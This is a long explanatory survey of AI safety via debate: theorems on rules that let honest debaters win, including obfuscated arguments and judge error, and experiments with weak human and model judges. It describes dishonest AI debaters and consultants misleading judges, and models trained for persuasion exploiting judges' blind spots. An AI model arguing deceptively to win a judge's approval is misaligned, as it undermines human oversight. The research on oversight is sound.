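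Researchers working on debate acknowledged in 2025 that earlier experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. In one proposed test, debaters would argue over whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. They could see the textbook's proof, but the judge could not. A dishonest debater could present a different but entirely correct proof, so the opponent couldn't win by finding a mathematical error. The honest debater would have to explain why one proof is more natural than the other, and the results would show how often honest debaters can turn that kind of expert intuition into an argument the judge can check.

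## Debate rules that let the honest side win

An honest opponent who cannot find the flaw in a long argument may still win if the rules limit how the other side can argue. Since 2018, computer scientists have proved several theorems about whether such rules are complete and sound. Rules are complete if a speaker who defends a true claim can win whatever the opponent does. They are sound if an opponent can defeat a false claim whatever its defender does. Rules that had the judge accept every claim would be complete but not sound.

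When chance affects the outcome of a debate, the honest side only has to win more often than not. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that under one set of rules, if the honest side plays well, a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Taking the majority result of 101 such debates would widen the gap from at least 20 percentage points to about 96.

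### Unlimited debaters and one checked step

The first theorem, from 2018, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a given range. Suppose the range is the numbers up to a million, and the judge has time to test only one of them. Alice states a total for the whole range and another for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until, after 20 halvings, only one number is left. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

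The same method works for all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits and takes about 1,000 rounds. No computer could go through all of those numbers one by one.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. A judge working alone can solve only problems where the computing time is limited in the same way. If one speaker can propose a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a timetable without clashes. Each further reply extends the range of problems the judge can settle, and a debate with enough rounds covers all of PSPACE, including perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems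 the judge could not solve alone, but nobody has proved it.

The judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation with a million elementary operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits (zeros or ones) to find the operation Bob chose, and three more for that operation's two inputs and the result Alice claimed. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit to what the judge reads.

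The debaters have the hard part, since Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to 1,000 binary digits takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. A real Bob would have to guess where the error is, and obfuscated arguments work because the opponent has to guess.

Irving and colleagues also tested the effect of a single rule, using a program as the judge. The program identified handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing the pixels. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, the judge was right 89% of the time. Without that rule, any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, and the judge was right 74% of the time. Both debaters could search thousands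 of possible continuations before each move, so they played nearly as well as the theorem assumes.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side no longer needs unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument, predicting what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgment. The other debater, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

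If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to solve the problem honestly. This holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power, because she can't use it to make a wrong step correct. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. In their example, an AI drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

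Under the 2018 rules, if an argument involves simulating random events, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely together, such as a coin landing heads 100 times in a row. In doubly-efficient debate, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines the outcome. If either debater picks at random, the result is random, so Alice cannot choose it.

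People also disagree, so Alice predicts how many would agree with her. In one example, she reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because she thinks three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them find such a flaw.

Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if each prediction is off by at most a small amount, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most K times that amount. The number of judgments needed grows with the square of K. Even for K = 1, the published rules require measuring the raters' opinion to within 1/600, which takes millions of judgments on the disputed step. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer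 judgments.

The more serious limit is that someone must be able to write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge. For a computer program, Alice would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works. An explanation that people can follow may be too long to write. The 2018 rules allow the debaters to expand only the disputed part, but this works only if Bob knows which part to dispute.

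### Putting probabilities on the parts

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one.

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward that is larger the more Bob agrees with her.
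2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A simple calculation shows what these probabilities imply about the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
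5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate goes back to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. At the last level the judge decides whether the subclaim is true, and Alice gains or loses by comparison with Bob's probability.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would have had a one in ten chance of picking it. Now he says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This implies that the claim is false, as he said at the start. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

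Bob can do this for any argument, on average over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, with effort "not too much greater" than hers. The result holds only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time, because each extra one multiplies their bound on Bob's effort by eight, which comes to a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims.

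A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and he again says that exactly one is false. Alice knows he is wrong, but whichever subclaim she picks, he is off by only 10 points. If she splits that one into ten, he can spread the error again and be off by only 1 point, and a third split reduces his error to 0.1. Alice still gains, but so little that it would take on the order of a thousand debates to notice that she was right.

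This is why the rules need a stable decomposition. A decomposition is stable to degree ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. When all ten subclaims have to be true, ρ is 10. When two thirds of a set of papers support a claim that needs only a majority, ρ is about 4, so to reverse the conclusion completely Bob has to be off by about 25 percentage points on some paper, and Alice can pick that paper. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that Alice gains more when Bob is finally caught than she lost before.

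If Alice has no stable way to divide up a true claim, she may lose even though she is right. Bob can still beat a false claim whether or not Alice divides it up in a stable way, so these rules can reject true claims but don't accept false ones.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in the original 2025 proof's definition of stability, and joined as co-authors for the July 2026 version. The corrected theorem still gives no guarantee for any single question. Bob's winning strategy can also depend on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

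### Refusing fragile arguments

In 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published simpler rules that handle the same kinds of problems. In the version by Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too much on small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. At the last level, the judge checks the remaining subclaim.

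In the earlier example, a claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers. If Alice counts 66 in its favour and the claim is false, she is wrong about at least 17 of them, so one random check will catch her at least about 26% of the time. If she counts only 50, a single error could overturn the majority, and one check may catch her only 2% of the time. Bob then objects that her argument is fragile, and she loses unless she finds a less fragile one.

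The measure behind this objection is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the ρ of the previous rules. Each subclaim gets a weight, and the weights in any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. With 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to lose the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

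He doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or estimate how likely they are. He only has to understand how they combine.

Suppose now that assessing each paper means splitting it into 99 parts, and each part into 99 more. After three levels there are 99³ = 970,299 final questions. If the rules limit the sensitivity of each split to 4, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. A true claim with suitable splits passes every run. One run may therefore give truth an advantage of less than 2 percentage points, but the debaters can repeat it. 191 runs, each ending in one human judgment, will catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. The number of runs needed is on the order of 64 rather than 970,299.

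Unlike prover-estimator debate, these rules work for each individual question, and arguing honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. That should make training easier, although Li and colleagues have not trained any debaters under these rules.

### How much further the cost can fall

Li and colleagues also prove that no debate rules can do much better without further assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are *d* levels, a judge needs on the order of ρ to the power of *d* questions to find the truth reliably. For a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a judge who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument.

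The count includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate could leave the judge with only one question, but the debaters would still have to work through all 970,299 questions.

The proof treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that the debaters can question but not inspect. It also assumes that all the final questions are different. The debaters can ask whether a given paper is sound, but they learn nothing from the answer about any other paper. Under those conditions, debaters who ask only a few questions will usually miss the small set of errors that would change the conclusion.

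Real judgments are often related. If 20 papers use the same faulty data, finding the fault in one settles the other 19. Debate rules that used such connections might get below the limit, but nobody has shown how in general. Much stronger checking methods exist for ordinary computer programs because the checker can read the code, which nobody can do for human judgment.

The judge may not need an opposing debater if a few wrong judgments don't matter. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single speaker who reports the result of a procedure that uses a long series of human judgments. If the result would stay the same with any 1% of the judgments wrong, the judge has to check only on the order of 100 of them, however long the series is. One version of the method relies on cryptography and assumes that the speaker's computing power is limited. The procedure has to be fixed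 in advance, whereas the debaters of Li and colleagues can divide up the claim as they go. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-speaker method works for all such procedures, because the judge has to check every judgment when they all matter.

Critics object that debate assumes the two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. The first objection applies to the original proposal more than to its successors, since doubly-efficient debate and the rules of Li and colleagues protect an honest debater even from a liar with unlimited computing power. The second is harder to answer, because the theorems prove that an honest strategy wins but cannot guarantee that training will produce a debater that uses it.

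### True claims that are fragile

The sensitivity of an argument depends on how its parts combine, and it can be worked out for some familiar patterns.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Something exists, and here is one example | 1 | 1 |
| Three of five lines of evidence are enough, and all five hold | 3 | 1.7 |
| A majority of 99 papers is enough, and 66 support the claim | 17 | 3.9 |
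| A majority of 99 papers is enough, and 55 support the claim | 6 | 9.2 |
| A majority of 99 papers is enough, and 50 support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 99 |

A single example has low sensitivity, even though one error overturns it, because Bob knows exactly where to look. A proof has high sensitivity because the error could be in any step. The claim that a program contains no security flaw also has high sensitivity, since every part of the program must be free of flaws.

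Li and colleagues think people should distrust an argument that relies on many uncertain judgments and collapses if one is wrong. That is reasonable for a review of 99 papers, but the rules also reject some true claims because they account for how subclaims combine and not for how reliable each one is. For example, they reject a proof even when a mathematician is nearly certain of every step, and they reject the result of an election won by one vote.

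Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and to debate only the rest. This could remove many of the longest chains of reasoning from the debate, but not those in law or philosophy that nobody can formalise.

A higher limit on sensitivity would admit more true claims. Raising the limit from 4 to 10 reduces the minimum number of papers Alice needs from 66 to 55 out of 99, but it increases the amount of search for three levels from on the order of 64 to on the order of 1,000. She can also look for another argument, because she needs only one stable decomposition. If she cannot rely on a narrow majority of papers, she might have a large trial that settles the question directly.

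She must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and an expert who recognises the right answer from long experience may not be able to do that. Everyone must agree beforehand on how the subclaims combine. In the example, a majority of correct papers settles the matter by definition, but in a real dispute one side may challenge the rule itself by saying that a single good experiment outweighs 60 weak ones.

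### When the judge gets the last step wrong

All these theorems rely on the judge's answers to the final questions. If the judge makes random mistakes on 1% of them, an honest Alice who goes through 191 runs under the rules of Li and colleagues would have an 85% chance of losing at least one. If three judges decided each final question by majority vote, and their mistakes were independent, her risk would fall to about 6%.

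More judges don't help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose only 49 of the 99 papers are correct and support the claim, but another 17 contain a statistical error that no judge recognises. Alice says 66 papers support the claim. Whichever one Bob picks, the judges agree with her, so she wins every time. If the judges missed the error in only 10 of the 17, one check would catch her 11% of the time, compared with 26% if they missed nothing.

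Alice also decides how to divide up the claim, so she can choose subclaims that judges are likely to get wrong. Blind spots that rarely matter in ordinary questions could then decide many debates. If judges always mistake a sound paper for a flawed one, an honest debater risks losing whenever she counts it as support, so she does better to leave it out.

The theorems therefore protect the conclusion that people would reach if they had time to judge every step, which is true only if their judgments are correct. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if the judge answered some limited or random set of questions wrongly. The 2026 version of the prover-estimator debate paper still lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

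## Experiments with non-expert judges of debates

In the theorems about debate, the honest side is guaranteed to win only if the judge answers the final question correctly. Experiments can measure how often real judges pick the true answer after hearing both sides. Some judges in these experiments had not read a text that the debaters could see. Others could see the whole problem but were worse than the debaters at solving it, and still others knew little about the subject and started with a wrong belief about it.

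### A story the judge has not read

Several research groups have used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on hard questions from it. People wrote the arguments, and the judges had limited access to the text. Neither format made the judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the text but hid it from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were AI models.

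Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) succeeded with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words and kept only the questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, read the story and argued for opposing answers over three rounds, using at most 900 words in total.

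| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | After reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |

Because the debaters defended opposing answers, 88% accuracy means that people chose the right answer 76 percentage points more often than the wrong one. Without help, the gap was only 20 points. The model judge chose wrong answers slightly more often without help, but chose right answers 52 points more often after the debates.

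Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 people as judges, then kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions best. They refined the procedure with these judges for five weeks before the final test, so the judges were not typical members of the public. The judges were also usually right when they were confident. In the debates they read as finished transcripts, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct.

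The judges could check only whether the debaters had quoted the story accurately. A program compared every quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. A verified quotation could still mislead, for example if a character was lying or a later page changed its meaning, but the opponent could then quote the passage that showed this.

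Most of truth's advantage seems to have come from these quotations. Khan and colleagues found that the model judge was less accurate when it saw only the arguments than when it saw both, and much more accurate when it saw only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side on balance. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. GPT-4o was also free to make things up when it argued for conspiracy theories, and truth had no measurable advantage on average in that case.

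Quotations also helped people who heard only one speaker. They were right 78% of the time with a consultant, compared with 60% without help. By contrast, the quiz takers whom Claude advised without quotations as a check gained nothing on average. Judges in consultancies went wrong mainly because they didn't get the consultant to produce the passages that would have exposed a wrong answer. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which passage to ask for, unlike Milgrom's used-car buyer, who can demand the inspection certificate because he knows there is one.

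In a debate, the opponent can check arguments that the judge cannot. When judges were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations. Letting judges question the debaters after each round did not make their decisions more accurate, perhaps because the opponent was already raising the points they would have asked about.

### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested whether greater skill helps debaters arguing for the true answer more than those arguing for the false one. For each turn, a model wrote up to 32 versions of its argument, and a second model without access to the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. Other debaters revised their drafts after criticism, and some used both methods. None of these methods used the correct answers, so they did not directly reward truth.

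Twenty debaters built this way from four AI models then played a tournament. Khan and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was generally higher, and the difference was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. When each then debated a copy of itself on new questions, the more persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often.

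Consultants showed the opposite pattern. Selecting their most persuasive arguments helped them more when they defended wrong answers, so the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues think this is because developers had already trained the models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones. But the debaters had the same kind of training, and selection helped them more when they were right, so the difference most likely comes from having an opponent.

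The more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations. A story normally contains more support for the right answer than for a wrong one, so getting better at finding quotations helps a debater more when defending the right answer. If this explains the result, persuasive skill may not favour truth in the same way on questions where neither side can produce evidence that the judge trusts. Also, selection only picks from what a model would have written anyway, while training can teach it new ways to win.

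### Judges who can see the whole problem

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judge only in access to information. The model judge could answer 92.5% of the questions once it had the story, so it could reason well enough for the task. Experiments with a hidden text therefore test how well debaters find and present evidence much more than how well judges assess reasoning beyond their own ability.

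This makes them a good model of some real disputes. A jury that has not read 10,000 pages of company emails can reach the right verdict if each side's lawyers find the relevant ones. But debate may not work as well when the judge already has all the evidence.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weak AI judges and stronger AI debaters. On mathematics, programming and logic problems, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy by less than in the hidden-text experiments, and it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly for the answer. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, since such a judge may not recognise the better argument. It could also lower accuracy when the judge and debaters were the same model, since the judge then has little to learn from them.

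In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether debate could supply reward labels, the verdicts of right or wrong that determine which answers a model is trained to repeat. One model, the proposer, answers a question and argues for its answer. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The consultancy version has no critic.

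The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A judge could check a criticism by tracing the program on an input the critic said would break it, or by testing the proposed rule on the example grids.

Accuracy alone would overstate the skill of a judge who accepts every answer, so Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1. It is the average of two scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong answers, and each is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts them all is 60% accurate but scores 75% on right answers and 0% on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

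| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
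| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover samples of correct verdicts. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. (The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.) Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was barely better than the judge or slightly worse, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

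Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at checking answers. It was not enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true of every debater, including the two whose criticism did not help. In the successful pairings, the judge ended up about as reliable as the critic, with a final score within three points of the critic's own.

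Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's lack of an advantage and the judge's failure to check also occurred together, so the experiment cannot show whether either alone would have prevented a gain.

The gains came largely from catching mistakes, as judges in the successful pairings endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often when there was a critic. In training, rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of verdicts, so developers could get most of the benefit from one answer and one criticism. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did best after one or two rounds.

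These results are better evidence for the value of a second opinion than for truth's persuasive advantage, because the critic chose its own side. It could agree with a right answer, so no speaker had to invent an objection to one. A judge who trusted the critic completely could have done better without becoming more resistant to a skilled liar. Elasky and colleagues also did not train a model on the labels.

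### What the speakers and judges already believe

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge debates about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges could draw on years of news about both subjects, but few could have assessed the underlying research. The researchers also instructed AI judges to play particular people with similar views. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy. The AI judges playing people were more accurate than both the real people and AI judges without such a role.

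Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that AI models won more debates about moral and other contentious questions when they defended a view they already held. Another of their results seems to contradict this. They showed a separate model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own view and one against it, and it tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence.

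Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one does not believe takes more effort and may therefore produce more elaborate arguments. This explanation comes from research on human liars, and they are unsure whether it applies to AI.

The judge's opinions could explain the contradiction more simply. The debates had a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when defending their own views, even if they argued for them less well. Without a right answer to go by, Haiku could check only whether an argument was coherent and fitted what it already thought.

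### 507 judges and unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues returned to questions with right answers in their 2026 study. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

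Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. They wrote each turn at the same time, because in the 2025 experiments the judge had usually favoured whoever spoke second. The 507 people whose answers Carro and colleagues analysed had promised not to look anything up, and they had no verified quotations. They could check only whether the arguments were consistent and fitted what they remembered. For example, one speaker in the supersonic debate mentions Concorde, and anyone who has heard of it will doubt the opponent's suggestion that there was nothing to ban.

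Each participant first chose the statement they thought was true, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

- **Debate (92 people):** accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debate corrected 19 people and misled 4.
- **Consultancy (80 people):** accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant corrected 16 people and misled 18.

After a debate, 35% of the people who started out wrong changed to the right answer, while only 11% of those who started out right changed to the wrong one. With a consultant, who speaks without an opponent, the figures were 41% and 44%. A consultant could therefore change people's minds easily, and about as easily toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. This agrees with the quiz experiments, in which Claude's arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally strong after accounting for the starting point.

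The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the number of tests that Carro and colleagues ran. It is less certain that debate leaves people better informed than consultancy. With groups of this size, the final accuracies of 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could differ by chance. The debate group also began 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Even 57.6% is modest, since it gives truth an advantage of only 15 points. People who began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, were still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

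One of the rules probably helped the true side. Carro and colleagues made debaters argue from a general position, so the one defending the false statement about American policy also had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. This rule stopped the debaters from drifting towards the same view in different words, but a liar free to choose a narrower falsehood would have been harder to refute. Another limitation is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

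Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, although accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. After debates, more confident answers were still more likely to be right. In a larger group that included people who later discussed their answers, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who were asked about the statement debated. This suggests that some had changed their minds about the subject as a whole, but the result is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

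### Model judges of the same debates

AI judges gained less consistently from the same debates. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o changed too little to rule out chance. Three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. The small models often favoured the argument that came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true argument came first and 27% when the false one did.

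The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so there were few errors to correct. Khan and colleagues' model judge had not been given the story it was asked about, so its accuracy had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues created judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold a false belief about the subject. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after the debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

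The models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stuck to the false answer may have been following the first instruction rather than finding the false side more persuasive. The human results are therefore better evidence about how debate affects judges who are sincerely mistaken.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, as Kenton's results implied. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in capability, and the small models too far below it. But by this reasoning, people should have gained little, since their gap was presumably the largest. They may have followed the arguments better than the small models did, even though they knew less about the subject.

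### Panels of judges

Several judges who hear the same debate can vote on the answer, or discuss the case before deciding. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and counted the majority answer as the group's. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%.

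Majority voting makes judges more accurate if each is usually right and less accurate if each is usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 35%. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they asked one model judge for several verdicts on the same case. Taking the majority raised accuracy by about 4 points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancies.

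Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking for 3 to 10 minutes and 62.2% afterward, although their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people exchanged arguments with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

In experiments with panels of AI judges, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were correct than when they were incorrect, which seems at first to show that falsehood is more persuasive than truth. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave one or two of them a false belief about the subject. The judges read the debate and then discussed it. A lone judge gave way 25.8% of the time when correct and 17.7% when incorrect. On panels of seven, minority judges gave way 16.5% of the time when correct and 8.6% when incorrect.

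Conformity explains most of what happened in these discussions. On panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Discussion lowered accuracy from 97% to 85% among judges assigned a true belief and raised it from 4% to 15% among those assigned a false one, as both groups moved towards the colleagues who disagreed with them. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 50.5% to 50.0%.

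Conformity can look like persuasion. Suppose that on panels of three, a lone dissenter switches to the majority's answer 20% of the time, whether or not the dissenter is right, and majority judges never switch. If the dissenter is wrong on 50 panels and right on 50, discussion corrects ten judges and misleads ten. If the dissenter is wrong on 80 panels and right on 20, discussion corrects 16 and misleads four. Someone who saw only the second set of panels might conclude that truth was more persuasive, although no judge had responded to the arguments.

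If judges were only conforming to the majority, correct and incorrect minorities would give way equally often, so conformity alone does not explain the gap between 25.8% and 17.7%. But on panels of three, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges assigned a false belief may also have followed their instructions more strictly. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a minority judge the same arguments with and without revealing how many colleagues hold each view.

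The pattern reversed when the judges were different AI models playing people of different backgrounds. On panels of three, correct minority judges gave in to the majority 18.7% of the time and incorrect ones 25.8%. On panels of seven, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The reversal was statistically significant only for the panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of these diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges.

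Different models make different mistakes, so a judge who is wrong is more likely to share a panel with judges who are right. Conformity may also have contributed. Diverse judges were right more often before the debate, so the correct majorities on panels of seven may have been larger on average, which would put more pressure on a wrong minority. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the roles at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

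Requiring agreement was the worst option for panels of identical judges, reducing their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that drop may come from counting as wrong the 4% of panels that failed to agree. Larger panels did not reliably help either, probably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

The gains in the table below compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate, except where they give a comparison with consultancy.

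| Study | Gap between speakers and judge | What the judge could check | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Limited access to a text | Limited parts of the text | None |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden text | What the debaters revealed of it | Better than consultancy with human debaters, no gain with AI debaters |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden story | Whether quotations were exact | 48% to 76% for a model judge, 60% to 88% for people |
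| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Ability | The whole problem | Small and inconsistent |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Ability | The problem, the answer and specific criticisms | 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings, none in two |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Specialist knowledge, with strong prior opinions | General knowledge of the subject | Better than consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Ability, on questions without a right answer | Coherence | Accuracy not measurable |
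| Carro and colleagues, 2026, human judges | Specialist knowledge and ability | Consistency and memory | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026, AI judges without assigned beliefs | Ability | Consistency and prior knowledge | From a loss of 25 points to a gain of 6 |

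## Biased judges and speakers trained to win

Most of these experiments relied on the AI speakers' existing ability to argue. Khan and colleagues went further by selecting each debater's most persuasive drafts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that political persuaders became less accurate as training made them more persuasive. A model trained over thousands of attempts to win a judge's approval may find weaknesses in the judge that nobody knew about.

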